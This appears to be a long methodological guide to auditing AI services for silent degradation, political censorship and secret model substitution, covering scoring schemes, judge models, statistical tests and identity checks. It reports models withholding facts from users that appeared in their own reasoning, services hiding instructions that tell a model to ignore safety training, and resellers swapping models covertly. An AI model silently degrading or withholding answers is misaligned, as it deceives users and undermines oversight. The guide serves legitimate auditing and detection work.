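| Expected fact | Weight | Answer to neutral prompt | Answer to prompt with trigger |
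|---|---|---|---|
| The combination raises the risk of serious bleeding | 3 | Stated | Stated |
| Avoid it unless the prescriber agrees | 3 | Stated | Missing |
| Paracetamol is usually a safer painkiller | 2 | Stated | Stated |
| Black stools or unusual bruising need medical attention | 2 | Stated | Missing |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 5 |

The score is the weight of the facts stated divided by the weight of all the facts:

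C = Σwᵢxᵢ ÷ Σwᵢ

Here *wᵢ* is the weight of fact *i*, and *xᵢ* is 1 if the answer states that fact and 0 if it doesn't. The neutral answer scores 1.0 and the other 0.5, even though everything in the weaker answer is true. The auditor should fix the list and weights before collecting any answers, and count false statements separately, because an answer could include all four facts and a dangerous mistake. Recording facts that an answer states only vaguely is also worthwhile, because "Some patients may wish to seek advice" doesn't tell this user to avoid the drug.

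The auditor also has to decide where the list of key facts comes from. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) listed the key facts that a correct answer had to contain. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to mention that she was a journalist and that the authorities had arrested her. They classed an answer as completely inaccurate if it failed to convey the key facts. They asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question in 100 separate conversations.

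About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers to questions in Chinese were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for models from outside China. Some of these answers disputed the question, some avoided the main point, and others made things up. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. An answer about internet censorship described the government's management of the internet as lawful but omitted the system that blocks foreign websites.

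This standard catches only the worst omissions, since an answer can convey the key facts and still leave out much that matters. The rates are also hard to compare when models refuse different shares of the questions. BaiChuan, a Chinese model from 2023, had a complete inaccuracy rate of only 8.32 percent, but it refused 60 percent of the questions and so had fewer chances to get one wrong.

As a check, Pan and Xu included 30 less sensitive questions. The Chinese models' refusal rates on these were much closer to those of the other models, whereas weaker ability or different training text should have produced a large gap here too. Models also refused more often in Chinese than in English, but language made less difference than the model's country of origin. These results make political restrictions a likely cause of the higher refusal rates, although the researchers caution that their study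 does not prove it.

An auditor without an expert list can compare a model's answers with those of other models. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) analysed 156,486 answers about 2,371 political figures from 14 models in six languages. It separated "hard censorship" (refusals and error messages) from "soft censorship" (omissions), and counted both whether or not they were deliberate. A judge model recorded whether each answer credited or accused the person in relation to certain crimes, human rights and the UN's development goals. Leaving out such a point counted as an omission if at least 80 percent of the models mentioned it.

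Only 3.3 percent of the answers were refusals. Baidu's model Wenxiaoyan seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but often left out points that other models made about them, so counting only refusals would have made it look more open than it was. For 310 figures from developed countries outside the study's main groups, at least one crime was widely mentioned. GPT-4o omitted at least one such crime for 9 percent of them.

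The evidence about China is limited. The models agreed on a crime or on opposition to one for only nine of the 57 figures born there, so one extra omission would raise a model's rate by 11 percentage points. Most of the models were Western, so a Chinese or Russian model could score lower for disagreeing with them. The researchers also did not control for length. Shorter biographies have to leave more out, and Wenxiaoyan, YandexGPT and Claude, which had high omission rates, wrote shorter answers on average.

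Agreement between models also can't reveal an omission that nearly all of them make. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) has the same limitation, since it scores how far a model's answers deviate from those of other models. DeepSeek-R1 deviated on 100 questions about sensitive Chinese subjects but not on 100 about American politics. The control questions help rule out a general difference in how the model discusses politics. But the score doesn't show which answers were better, and most of the comparison models were again Western.

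Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, took their list from the model itself. DeepSeek-R1 displays its reasoning before its answer, so they could look for words that appeared in the reasoning and then disappeared. They asked about 646 subjects that Chinese authorities had censored, and gave each answer a relevance score:

relevance = topic words in the answer ÷ topic words in the reasoning × 100

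Twelve requests produced an error message or a blank. In another 72 cases, about 11 percent, the reasoning used words from the topic but the answer used none of them. Answers on 20 unrelated subjects showed no such failures. This is good evidence that the model could discuss, at least in its reasoning, something it then withheld from the user. But there were few control questions, and they also left out the phrase "in China", so the two sets differed in more than how sensitive their topics were.

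Counting words can also make a refusal look like an omission. A standard apology contains no words from the topic, so it would score zero, as an evasive answer would. This may partly explain why Qiu and colleagues recorded hard refusals for only 1.9 percent of subjects, while Pan and Xu found that DeepSeek refused about 36 percent of their questions. The studies also used different questions and may have used different versions of the model. To detect silent degradation, an auditor has to read the zero-scoring answers and set aside the open refusals.

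The researchers then fed R1's reasoning to another model, DeepSeek-V3, and treated its reply as the answer R1 should have given. Words such as "transparency", "objective", "suggestion" and "improve" often appeared in V3's reply but not in R1's. Some of these differences may point to censorship. Others would be expected if V3 was commenting on R1's plan instead of answering the original question. Comparing two V3 replies to the same reasoning would have shown how much V3's wording varied anyway.

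Most commercial services hide the full reasoning, which rules out this method. For detecting silent degradation, the best list of expected facts probably comes from the same service's answers to neutral prompts. An auditor could collect 20 such answers and list the facts that appear in at least 16. This excludes facts that the service never tells anyone. The auditor then needs fresh neutral answers for the comparison, because the original 20 will match a list drawn from them better than new answers would.

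### Counting words, hedges and syllables

Refusals can be so rare that auditors learn almost nothing from them. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) ran 40,800 tests on six models and found refusals in 0.07 percent, or about 29. But the number of warnings and conditional phrases the models added varied with the type of book and especially the wording of the question. A program can count phrases such as "may" and "consult a professional" per 100 words and compare the two arms of a test.

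Extra hedging can make answers better or worse. To tell which, an auditor can mix questions that have settled answers with questions on which experts disagree. Suppose a service hedges on 5 of 50 settled questions and 40 of 50 disputed ones when the prompt is neutral, but on 25 settled and 41 disputed questions when the prompt includes the suspected trigger. Nearly all the extra hedging is on settled questions, where it isn't needed, which is good evidence of degradation. If it had been on disputed questions instead, the answers might have improved.

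Length is even easier to count, but it is just as easy to misread, because a shorter answer may simply contain less padding. Pan and Xu found that Chinese models gave shorter answers on average, even after excluding refusals, and the study's inaccuracy rates gave some evidence of what the short answers lacked. An auditor can check for missing facts as well as length. A reply that is 40 percent shorter but contains every expected fact is probably an improvement for most readers.

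Readability formulas are a little more elaborate. The Flesch Reading Ease score uses the average lengths of sentences and words:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

Higher scores mean easier text. "Do not take these two drugs together" has seven words and nine syllables, and scores 91. "Concurrent administration is contraindicated" gives much the same advice and scores −114. If a model leaves "do not" out of the simpler sentence, the advice is reversed but the sentence still scores 83. The formula can therefore be used to find text that many patients would struggle to read, but not to detect bad advice.

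Scherr (2026), in *AI conversation audit*, applied this formula and several other automatic measures to 1,320 answers about health. The answers came through the API from GPT-4o, GPT-5.2-chat and GPT-5.2-thinking, which stood in for different levels of ChatGPT access. The more capable models wrote longer and more readable answers. Answers became harder to read when the question mentioned something a social media influencer had done. The average Flesch score was 37, and no answer was as easy to read as experts recommend for patients.

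Answers about the same health subject resembled one another, so the 1,320 answers provided about as much information on readability as 31 independent ones would. Scherr acknowledges that this is too few to be confident about moderate differences. Mentioning an influencer also adds something to discuss, which may itself make the answer more complex.

Other automatic scores may not measure what their names suggest. Scherr used a small classifier to rate six kinds of bias from 0 to 1, and the average for religious bias was 0.65. Answers about subjects such as fitness and diabetes probably did not contain that much religious bias. The averages for the other five were all between 0.68 and 0.72, which suggests that the classifier was responding to some general feature of the text. An auditor should read a sample of high-scoring answers before reporting a result like this.

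### Using a model as the judge

For open-ended answers, many researchers now use a judge model, which is a language model that rates answers or chooses between them. It can read thousands of answers overnight and, unlike a word count, can follow an argument. But judge models tend to favour longer answers, answers shown in a particular position and answers written in a style like their own.

In a blind pairwise comparison, the judge sees one request and two unlabelled answers and chooses the better one. The auditor should always show the judge the neutral version of the request, since the judge might otherwise react to the trigger. The answers may still reveal the trigger. In the tests by Gupta and colleagues, details of the described user appeared in up to 65 percent of responses, sometimes as a greeting from the user's culture. The auditor may have to remove such phrases before the judge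 sees the answers.

To correct for position, the auditor runs every comparison twice, with the answers in opposite orders. Suppose the judge prefers the neutral answer in 70 of 100 pairs when it comes first and in 45 of the same pairs when it comes second. The neutral answer wins 57.5 percent of the time on average, and coming first adds 12.5 percentage points. If the auditor had always put the neutral answer first, the 70 percent would have looked like strong evidence of degradation. The auditor can also check the judge with control pairs, in which both answers come from the same prompt. Over both orders, the judge should choose each answer about half the time.

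Length is harder to correct for. An auditor might compare only answers of similar length, or adjust the scores statistically as if all answers were equally long. But if a service degrades its answers by cutting material, the adjustment removes the effect the auditor is looking for. It is safer to report results with and without the adjustment, and to have the judge check for each expected fact separately so that padding doesn't raise the score.

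If both answers come from the same model, a judge's preference for its own style should affect them about equally. But if the service has secretly replaced one model with another, a judge that resembles the original might mark down the replacement's answers for their style, even when the content is equally good. To reduce this bias, auditors can use judges from different developers or have another model rewrite both answers in the same style, though rewriting may also repair the faults they want to find.

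*Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) similarly tests a judge for bias between languages. The judge had given lower scores to answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew than to answers in English, Chinese or Brazilian Portuguese. The researchers translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers originally written in English still scored higher, so the judge was not just marking answers down for being in Hindi.

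Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, used a judge model to test whether people who write less fluent English get worse answers. They translated writing requests from Chinese users into English at different levels of fluency, gave 5,000 versions to 34 open-weight models and had the judge rate each answer out of five. They showed the judge a good translation of each request, so clumsy wording could not directly lower the rating. A one-point improvement in one aspect of fluency, rated from one to four, was associated with answers scoring 0.04 to 0.14 points higher. For comparison, a tenfold increase in model size was associated with a gain of about 0.21 points.

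Some of that difference may be a reasonable response to vaguer requests. To produce the least fluent versions, the researchers told a model to make the content vague or underdeveloped, which gives any assistant less to work with. Human raters scored a sample of the translations 4.13 out of five for preserving the meaning, so the translations kept most of it but not all.

Zhou and colleagues also compared the judge's ratings of 100 answers with the average ratings from two people. The correlation was 0.55, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A judge like this can detect differences between large groups of answers, but its rating of a single answer is not very reliable.

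CrowdStrike had a person score 85 answers and found that its judge was 91 percent accurate at identifying vulnerable code. That sounds reassuring, but the judge also has to be equally accurate with and without the trigger. Suppose 20 percent of the code is vulnerable in both arms, and the judge catches 90 percent of it. It also wrongly flags 5 percent of the safe code in the neutral arm, but 15 percent in the trigger arm, perhaps because a word such as "Tibet" in the code makes it more suspicious. The rates of vulnerable code it reports are then:

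- neutral arm: 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 22 percent
- trigger arm: 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 30 percent

A judge that is right 90 percent of the time overall can still produce a false gap of eight points, about as large as the one for Tibet. There is no sign that this happened at CrowdStrike, but 85 answers spread over 121 versions of the prompt were too few to rule it out. Human raters should check enough answers from each arm, without knowing which arm they came from. For code, attacking the finished programs to see which attacks succeed would be better still.

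### Differences without a known cause

The studies provide strong evidence that models' answers can vary with the subject and with what the prompt reveals about the user. Most cannot establish the cause, because they usually observe finished models, and politics, training data and ordinary engineering choices can all affect an answer in the same way.

One exception is a Nature paper on the effects of Chinese state media, described in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026). To test a possible cause, the researchers took Llama 2 13B, which had seen little or no such material, and trained it further on 6,400 examples of state-scripted news. The retrained model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original in nearly 80 percent of comparisons. A developer could therefore cause such a slant just by collecting text from the web. The researchers could not retrain Claude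 or GPT-4o, so they asked both models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Claude Opus's Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than its English one 88.2 percent of the time, and GPT-4o's was 84 percent of the time. Those gaps are consistent with an effect of Chinese training data but don't prove it.

Moving a model to another host can also change its answers, which makes the cause harder to identify. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* found that the ordinary version of DeepSeek-R1 deviated on Chinese subjects but the copy on Amazon's cloud did not. However, CrowdStrike had found political refusals when running the published weights without an outside filter. Amazon's copy may have had different settings or instructions, or the two studies may have measured different behaviors of the same model.

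Few of these studies also score whether the model told the user what might be influencing its answer. *Value Leakage* (2026) did so for advice about job offers where the model's developer was either the user's current employer or the company making the offer. Claude Fable 5 was the only model that mentioned a possible conflict of interest at a meaningful rate. It often did so when its developer was making the offer, which at least gave the user a reason to get advice elsewhere.

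## How many requests a test needs

Gupta and colleagues collected more than 35,000 programs, and one effect they measured was a fall of only 1.54 percentage points. Few outside auditors can send that many requests, and chance alone often produces a gap of several points in a small test. Before starting, an auditor has to work out how large a gap chance could produce and how many requests it would take to detect a gap that matters.

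### Swapping the labels

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no effect. In a paired test, this means that answers do not depend on the trigger. If so, the two answers in any pair are exchangeable, meaning they were just as likely to have arrived the other way round. An auditor can therefore swap the labels "neutral" and "trigger" in some pairs and recalculate the gap, to see what gaps chance would produce.

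Suppose an auditor has eight scripts with ten planted faults each. The auditor sends three copies of each script at the same time, two with a neutral sentence (the control pair) and one with the suspected trigger. Each response's score is the number of faults it fixes.

| Script | Neutral | Neutral, repeated | Trigger | Neutral minus repeat | Neutral minus trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
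| 2 | 7 | 8 | 6 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 8 | 9 | 6 | −1 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 | −1 | −1 |
| 7 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 59 | 58 | 47 | 1 | 12 |

The first set of neutral answers fixed 12 more faults than the trigger answers. Swapping the neutral and trigger labels on one script reverses the sign of its difference, and with eight scripts there are 2⁸, or 256, ways to choose which ones to swap. Only four of these arrangements, including the real one, put the neutral answers ahead by 12 or more, and another four put the trigger answers ahead by at least that much. The p-value is the share of arrangements with a gap at least as large as the real one, which is 8 in 256, or 3.1 percent. The result is significant by the usual 5 percent standard.

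The scores within the control pairs differed on six of the eight scripts, once by two faults, so a difference of one or two faults on a single script means little. These differences went in both directions and almost cancelled out, leaving a total gap of one fault. Every arrangement in the same permutation test gives a gap at least that large, so the p-value is 100 percent. A significant gap in the control pairs would have suggested a problem with the test, such as better service for whichever request arrived first.

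Five pairs are too few for this test, because even if the neutral answer wins every time, the p-value is 2 in 32, or 6.3 percent. With 100 pairs there are more than 10³⁰ arrangements, so a computer tries a random sample of them. *AgentProv* (2026), a method for comparing API providers, tries 1,000 arrangements. It swaps labels only between answers to the same kind of prompt, because answers to different kinds are not interchangeable.

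The swaps also have to match how the auditor assigned the labels. In the earlier test of Claude, each of four accounts kept one sentence for half the run. If the accounts themselves might get different service, the only valid rearrangements are the six ways of giving two of the four accounts the rival sentence, which are too few to reach the 5 percent standard. It is better to toss a coin for each script to decide which account sends which sentence, unless the service remembers an account's earlier messages.

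### Sample sizes for a pass or a fail

If answers are graded pass or fail, the permutation test becomes McNemar's test, which ignores pairs in which both answers pass or both fail. In each remaining pair only one answer passes, and under the null hypothesis it is equally likely to be the neutral or the trigger answer.

*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) illustrates this with airway tests on 21 children before and after a transplant. The result changed for eight children, seven in one direction and one in the other. The exact version of the test gives a p-value of 7.0 percent. The "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result, gives 3.9 percent. The paper recommends the mid-p version because the exact one missed too many real effects, while the mid-p version kept false alarms below 5 percent in all 9,595 situations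 checked. An auditor should choose a version before seeing the data, because the choice can determine whether a change counts as statistically significant.

To plan a test, the auditor also chooses its power, the chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. A common choice is 80 percent power at 5 percent significance. If the two arms are independent and their success rates are *p₁* and *p₂*, each arm needs about

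n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. For a fall from 80 to 70 percent, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01, or about 290 requests per arm.

Pairing reduces this number because a hard task tends to fail in both arms. If a share *b* of pairs fail only with the trigger and a share *c* fail only without it, the test needs about

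n = 7.85 × (b + c) ÷ (b − c)²

With *b* at 20 percent and *c* at 10 percent, the test needs about 235 pairs, or 470 requests instead of 580. The saving is larger when the two arms agree more often. If 12 percent of pairs failed only with the trigger and 2 percent only without it, the fall would still be ten points, but about 110 pairs would be enough.

| Fall in success | Design | Number needed | Total requests |
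|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 70% | Independent arms | 290 per arm | 580 |
| 80% to 70% | Pairs, with *b* = 20% and *c* = 10% | 235 pairs | 470 |
| 80% to 75% | Independent arms | 1,090 per arm | 2,180 |
| 80% to 77% | Independent arms | 2,940 per arm | 5,880 |

Because the formulas divide by the square of the gap, halving the gap roughly quadruples the cost. These totals exclude control pairs.

For scores such as faults fixed, an auditor can estimate the variance from the control pairs. In the table, the differences between the two scores in each control pair have a variance of about 1.27, so detecting an average loss of half a fault would take about 7.85 × 1.27 ÷ 0.5², or 40 pairs. That assumes the trigger harms every script about equally, and eight control pairs give only a rough estimate of the variance, so a cautious auditor would plan for more.

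An estimate of how many requests a test needs may also be wrong on another day. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 5 at high and low reasoning effort on the same kinds of problem. It needed 104 pairs to tell the two settings apart on 24 October and only 26 on 11 November. Some of that difference may be chance, but the measured gap in accuracy between the settings had grown from 11 to 27 points.

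### Triggers that fire only sometimes

A classifier may flag only some of the requests that an auditor expects it to flag. If being flagged lowers a request's chance of success by ten points, but the classifier flags only 30 percent of the suspect requests, the average success rate falls by three points, from 80 to 77 percent. The test then needs about 2,940 requests per arm, ten times as many as before.

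Better tasks can recover much of this loss. An auditor might find tasks on which success drops from 80 to 20 percent whenever the trigger fires. If it fires on 30 percent of requests, average success still falls by 18 points, and about 95 requests per arm are enough to detect the drop.

An auditor needs even fewer requests if individual affected answers can be recognised. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) analyses a reseller that secretly sends a fraction ε of requests to a cheaper model. The number of requests needed to detect the substitute grows roughly as 1/ε when single answers can identify it, but as 1/ε² when only the average shifts. In tests on commercial models, a substitute that answered 40 percent of requests took about 8 requests to detect, and one that answered 5 percent took about 64, an eightfold increase. With 1/ε² growth, the increase would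 have been 64-fold. Silent degradation usually follows 1/ε² growth, because a vague or incomplete answer looks like something the normal model might have written.

Random sampling is hopeless for very rare triggers. At 0.03 percent, Anthropic's estimate for the original limit on Fable 5, the chance that *n* random requests include at least one affected answer is

1 − (1 − 0.0003)ⁿ

If 0.03 percent of answers are weakened, an auditor would need about 10,000 requests for a 95 percent chance of receiving at least one. On average, three of the 10,000 answers would be weakened, but the auditor would have no way to recognise them. Detecting the change by comparing average success rates would take about 2.8 billion requests per arm, because a fall of ten percentage points in 0.03 percent of answers lowers the overall rate by only 0.003 points.

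*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes how a rare event can mislead researchers who do not do this arithmetic. The study examined how models behave when a tool fails rarely, and the researchers expected a sharp change in behaviour at the lowest failure rates. None of the 90 test conditions at the three lowest rates, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, recorded a failure. With at most 50 trials per condition, this was almost exactly the result to expect by chance. On a summary graph, the empty results would have looked identical to the expected change.

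An auditor therefore has to guess the trigger and write requests that contain it. According to Anthropic's figures, the limit could have affected three in ten requests from the organisations it was aimed at. An auditor who imitated those organisations' requests well would need thousands of requests per arm, which is expensive but possible.

### More answers or more tasks

With a fixed budget, an auditor can run a few tasks many times or many tasks once. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the smallest average gap that a paired test can detect with 80 percent power. In simplified form, it is

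δ = 2.8 × √[(ω² + 2σ² ÷ K) ÷ n]

Here *n* is the number of tasks and *K* is the number of times each task is run in each arm. σ² measures how much repeated answers to one task vary, and ω² measures how much the real gap varies from task to task. Running each task more times reduces only the σ² term, while adding tasks reduces both.

In Miller's example, with ω² at 1/9 and σ² at 1/6, the smallest gap that 198 tasks can detect when each is run once is 13.2 points. Running each task ten times lowers this to 7.5 points. By the same formula, further repeats could never lower it below 6.6 points, but using the same 1,980 requests per arm on 1,980 different tasks would lower it to 4.2 points.

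Repeated runs are still useful when good tasks, such as scripts with carefully planted faults, are scarce. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that variation among answers to the same question usually added more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 tasks, the difference between two typical models had to be 11 points to be significant without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging over many answers. An audit compares a model with itself, so the two arms should agree even more closely, unless the trigger harms only some tasks.

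Repeating one task hundreds of times can establish whether that task gets worse answers with the trigger. This helps if the auditor suspects that a classifier flags particular requests, but the result doesn't show whether other tasks are affected.

As with Scherr's health answers, repeated answers and closely related questions don't count as independent evidence. Miller analysed DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and found that the true margin of error was three times the margin calculated by treating every question as independent. The test was therefore only about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions.

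### Many topics and early stopping

An auditor who does not know which topics trigger degraded answers may test 50 topics at once. At 5 percent significance, these tests will produce an average of 2.5 false alarms even if the service treats every topic equally, with a 92 percent chance of at least one. Scoring each topic for accuracy, length, hedging, omissions and tone raises the number of tests to 250 and the average number of false alarms to 12.5. Reporting only the topic with the worst result would make a service that treats all topics equally appear to degrade that one.

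The simplest correction divides the 5 percent by the number of tests, so with 50 topics it flags a topic only if its p-value is below 0.1 percent. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 5 percent divided by 50, the next with 5 percent divided by 49, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is looser still, and limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged topics. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies either method to every comparison, including any the user might prefer to leave out of a report.

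A stricter threshold requires more requests. At 0.1 percent significance, detecting a fall from 80 to 70 percent takes about 630 requests per arm instead of 290, or 63,000 requests for 50 topics. An auditor could instead test every topic at the ordinary threshold, which takes 29,000 requests, and then retest the flagged ones with new requests. Retesting five topics at 1 percent significance would add about 4,300. But a real effect would then have to be detected twice, and with 80 percent power each time, the chance of that is only 64 percent.

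Checking the results repeatedly also produces false alarms. Someone who checks at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first p-value below 5 percent will wrongly accuse an honest service about 19 percent of the time. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that an auditor who keeps checking long enough is certain to get a significant result eventually, even if there is nothing to find.

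One recommended method is based on betting and lets an auditor stop at any time. The auditor starts with one imaginary dollar and, before comparing each pair of answers, stakes part of the money on the neutral answer being better. With a stake of one half, a win multiplies the money by 1.5, a loss multiplies it by 0.5 and a tie leaves it unchanged. If the trigger does nothing, the money does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 5 percent. The auditor can therefore stop and report a difference once the money reaches $20, which eight straight wins would achieve.

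Zhang, Zhang and Liu use the same method. Their null hypothesis is the accusation that a reseller treats requests for high and low reasoning effort alike, and they certify the service only if the high-effort answers win often enough. Seven pairs were enough for some models. This null hypothesis puts the burden of proof on the service, but it works only where an honest service should produce a difference, which is not the case in most tests for silent degradation.

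The bets can also change during a test, as long as the auditor places each one before seeing the answer. *Betting against the simulator* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive bets in simulated audits of an API. When the API's model changed in a way the designers had not anticipated, the scoring rule they had fitted in advance never detected the change, while rules that learned during the audit detected it every time, after 78 to 130 requests.

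The auditor should fix most other choices before sending the first request, so that the answers cannot influence them. A written plan should list the suspected triggers, tasks, scoring rules, number of requests, treatment of refusals and smallest gap that would matter to users. Publishing the plan early could warn the provider, so the auditor can instead leave a dated copy with someone else and release it with the results.

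### Reading a null result

If the test finds no significant difference, the auditor should report how large an effect the data still allow. For example, if 290 requests per arm give success rates of 80 percent without the trigger and 79 percent with it, the 95 percent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 7.6 points to a rise of 5.5. This is good evidence against an average fall of ten points on tasks like these, but not against a fall of five.

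The limit is weaker for a trigger that fires only sometimes. If the trigger fired on 30 percent of requests, the test could have missed a 25-point drop in the affected answers, because the average would have fallen by only 7.6 points.

A simpler calculation works when a degraded answer would be recognisable. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical studies, gives the "rule of three": after *n* trials with no events, the 95 percent upper limit on the event rate is about 3/*n*. If none of 1,000 answers contains an unmistakable sign of degradation, the rate for such requests is probably below 0.3 percent. That limit is still ten times Anthropic's estimate for Fable 5.

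Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes a related calculation for safety tests. If a model misbehaves in 1 percent of trials, a test needs 299 trials to bring the chance of seeing no misbehaviour below 5 percent. When misbehaviour is much rarer, a clean result provides little evidence about its rate. After 520 clean trials, the odds that the true rate is 0.1 percent rather than 0.05 percent fall only to 0.77 times their earlier value.

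Kaur's solution is a test that better separates good systems from bad ones. If a test would catch a bad system 90 percent of the time and wrongly flag a good one 10 percent of the time, a single clean result cuts the odds that the system is bad to a ninth of what they were. This is another reason for an auditor to use a few tasks that a weakened model would almost certainly fail, rather than thousands of ordinary questions.

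These limits apply only to the triggers, tasks and accounts in the test, on the days it ran. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues note that one failure proves a system has a weakness, but passing a targeted test does not certify the whole system. If the trigger in the example with 290 requests per arm was a mention of working for a rival AI company, the auditor could report with 95 percent confidence that the mention lowered success on these tasks by no more than 7.6 points on average.

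## Checking which model is answering, and whether it has changed

An auditor who cannot afford the hundreds of requests needed to test quality can check, for much less money, whether a service is running the model it names. Models differ in the words they use most often, the obscure facts they get right and even the numbers they give when asked for a random one. An identity test can therefore compare a service's answers with those of a reference model without judging whether they are good.

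Researchers designed most of these tests to check resellers, also called relays, which pass customers' requests to other companies' models. A reseller can profit by charging for an expensive model and secretly using a cheap one. Several of the tests use the developer's own API as the trusted reference, so they would need some changes to check the developer.

### Comparing samples of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared two sets of answers to the same prompts, one from a trusted copy of the model and one from the service. They counted the positions at which two answers have the same token, or the same character if the service returns only text. Their statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy, is

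MMD = (average match within the reference answers) + (average match within the service's answers) − 2 × (average match between the two sets)

Suppose two reference answers match on average at 20 of 50 positions, two answers from the service at 24, and one answer from each set at 15. The result, before scaling, is 20 + 24 − 2 × 15 = 14. If both sets came from the same model, the three averages would be about equal and the result would be near zero. A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a result of 14 or more.

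In simulations, models continued 25 snippets of Wikipedia, ten times each. The test had a median detection rate of 77.4 percent for models the researchers had quantised (stored at lower precision, which makes them cheaper to run) or watermarked. It always detected a switch to a different model, except between some members of the Llama family, where it succeeded about three-quarters of the time. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was computer code and the test used Wikipedia. This is encouraging for detecting the kind of add-on Anthropic said it might use on Fable 5, but the researchers retrained the whole model and applied the change to every request.

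In tests in summer 2024, 11 of 31 commercial versions of four Llama models differed from the weights Meta had published, including every version from Perplexity. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Auditing one version with one set of prompts cost less than a dollar.

A mismatch doesn't necessarily mean worse answers. On a set of programming tasks, the distance between two versions explained only about 39 percent of the variation in their accuracy gaps. A version that passes may still have different weights. All the versions from Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed, although the company had disclosed that it quantised models.

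Sending the same prompt ten times also looks unusual, and a dishonest provider might notice. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, sent each prompt only once, using 100 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations. Their method needs a copy of the model on the auditor's own machine, so it only works for models with public weights.

The local copy ranks every possible next token by probability, so a token in the service's answer that was the copy's third choice has rank 3. For each of 100 prompts, the auditor averages the logarithms of these ranks over the service's whole answer, does the same for 100 answers from the local copy, and finds where the service's score falls among the copy's scores. If the two models are the same, the service's score is equally likely to fall anywhere from bottom to top. If its positions for the 100 prompts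 bunch together, the models probably differ. The audit takes 100 paid requests and 10,000 local answers, which a single graphics card can generate.

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests sent to a substitute model from none to all and averaged the detection rates. Their test averaged 0.39 for a heavily quantised (4-bit) Gemma model, compared with 0.21 for Gao's method. For the milder 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, it averaged about 0.05, no better than the false-alarm rate. It did much better at detecting hidden instructions to ignore safety training, averaging 0.86 to 0.90. So an identity test can also detect prompt modification, at least when the hidden text changes answers to ordinary questions.

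Tests that compare text can be sensitive to trivial differences. One host of a Mistral model left out the space at the start of every answer, and Gao's method flagged it every time. When Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the method flagged the host 21 percent of the time.

### Obscure facts and favourite numbers

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) checks which model is answering by asking questions that one model keeps answering with the same figure and other models often answer differently. The questions can't be too easy, since any good model gives the same height for Mount Everest, or too obscure, since a model may then guess differently each time. The figure can be wrong, because the test checks only whether the service repeats it.

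The auditor has the trusted model propose names with numerical values, asks about each one again under different instructions and settings, and keeps the questions that always get the same answer. The auditor then asks those questions again to measure how often the model still contradicts itself. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 224 questions remained, and the model contradicted itself on three of them (1.3 percent). To allow for chance, the method uses the 99 percent upper confidence limit on that rate, which is about 4.4 percent here. A reseller fails if its mismatch rate is significantly above that limit, which requires about 16 mismatches in the 224 questions. One reseller had a mismatch rate of 13.4 percent and failed, while another had 5.4 percent and passed.

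Among 16 models, the test caught all 155 substitutions by a model in the same or a lower price tier. It raised no false alarms in 16 tests of the genuine model or in 28 later ones, though 44 clean results can't rule out a false-alarm rate of up to 7 percent. Auditing GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model the researchers priced, cost $0.67, excluding the cost of creating the questions. Seven of the 28 models they audited on six resale platforms failed, including six sold as Claude.

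Fang and colleagues also changed the system prompt, the randomness of the model's word choice and the background documents attached to a request. Their test, KBF, still caught all 60 substitutions, with no false alarms in 30 tests of the genuine model. Gao's method also caught all 60, but flagged the genuine model in 29 of 30 tests. Those flags are false alarms if the auditor is checking only whether the reseller swapped the model. But an auditor looking for hidden instructions would want to know that the system prompt had changed, and KBF would probably miss this, because a model told to give vague advice still recalls the same facts.

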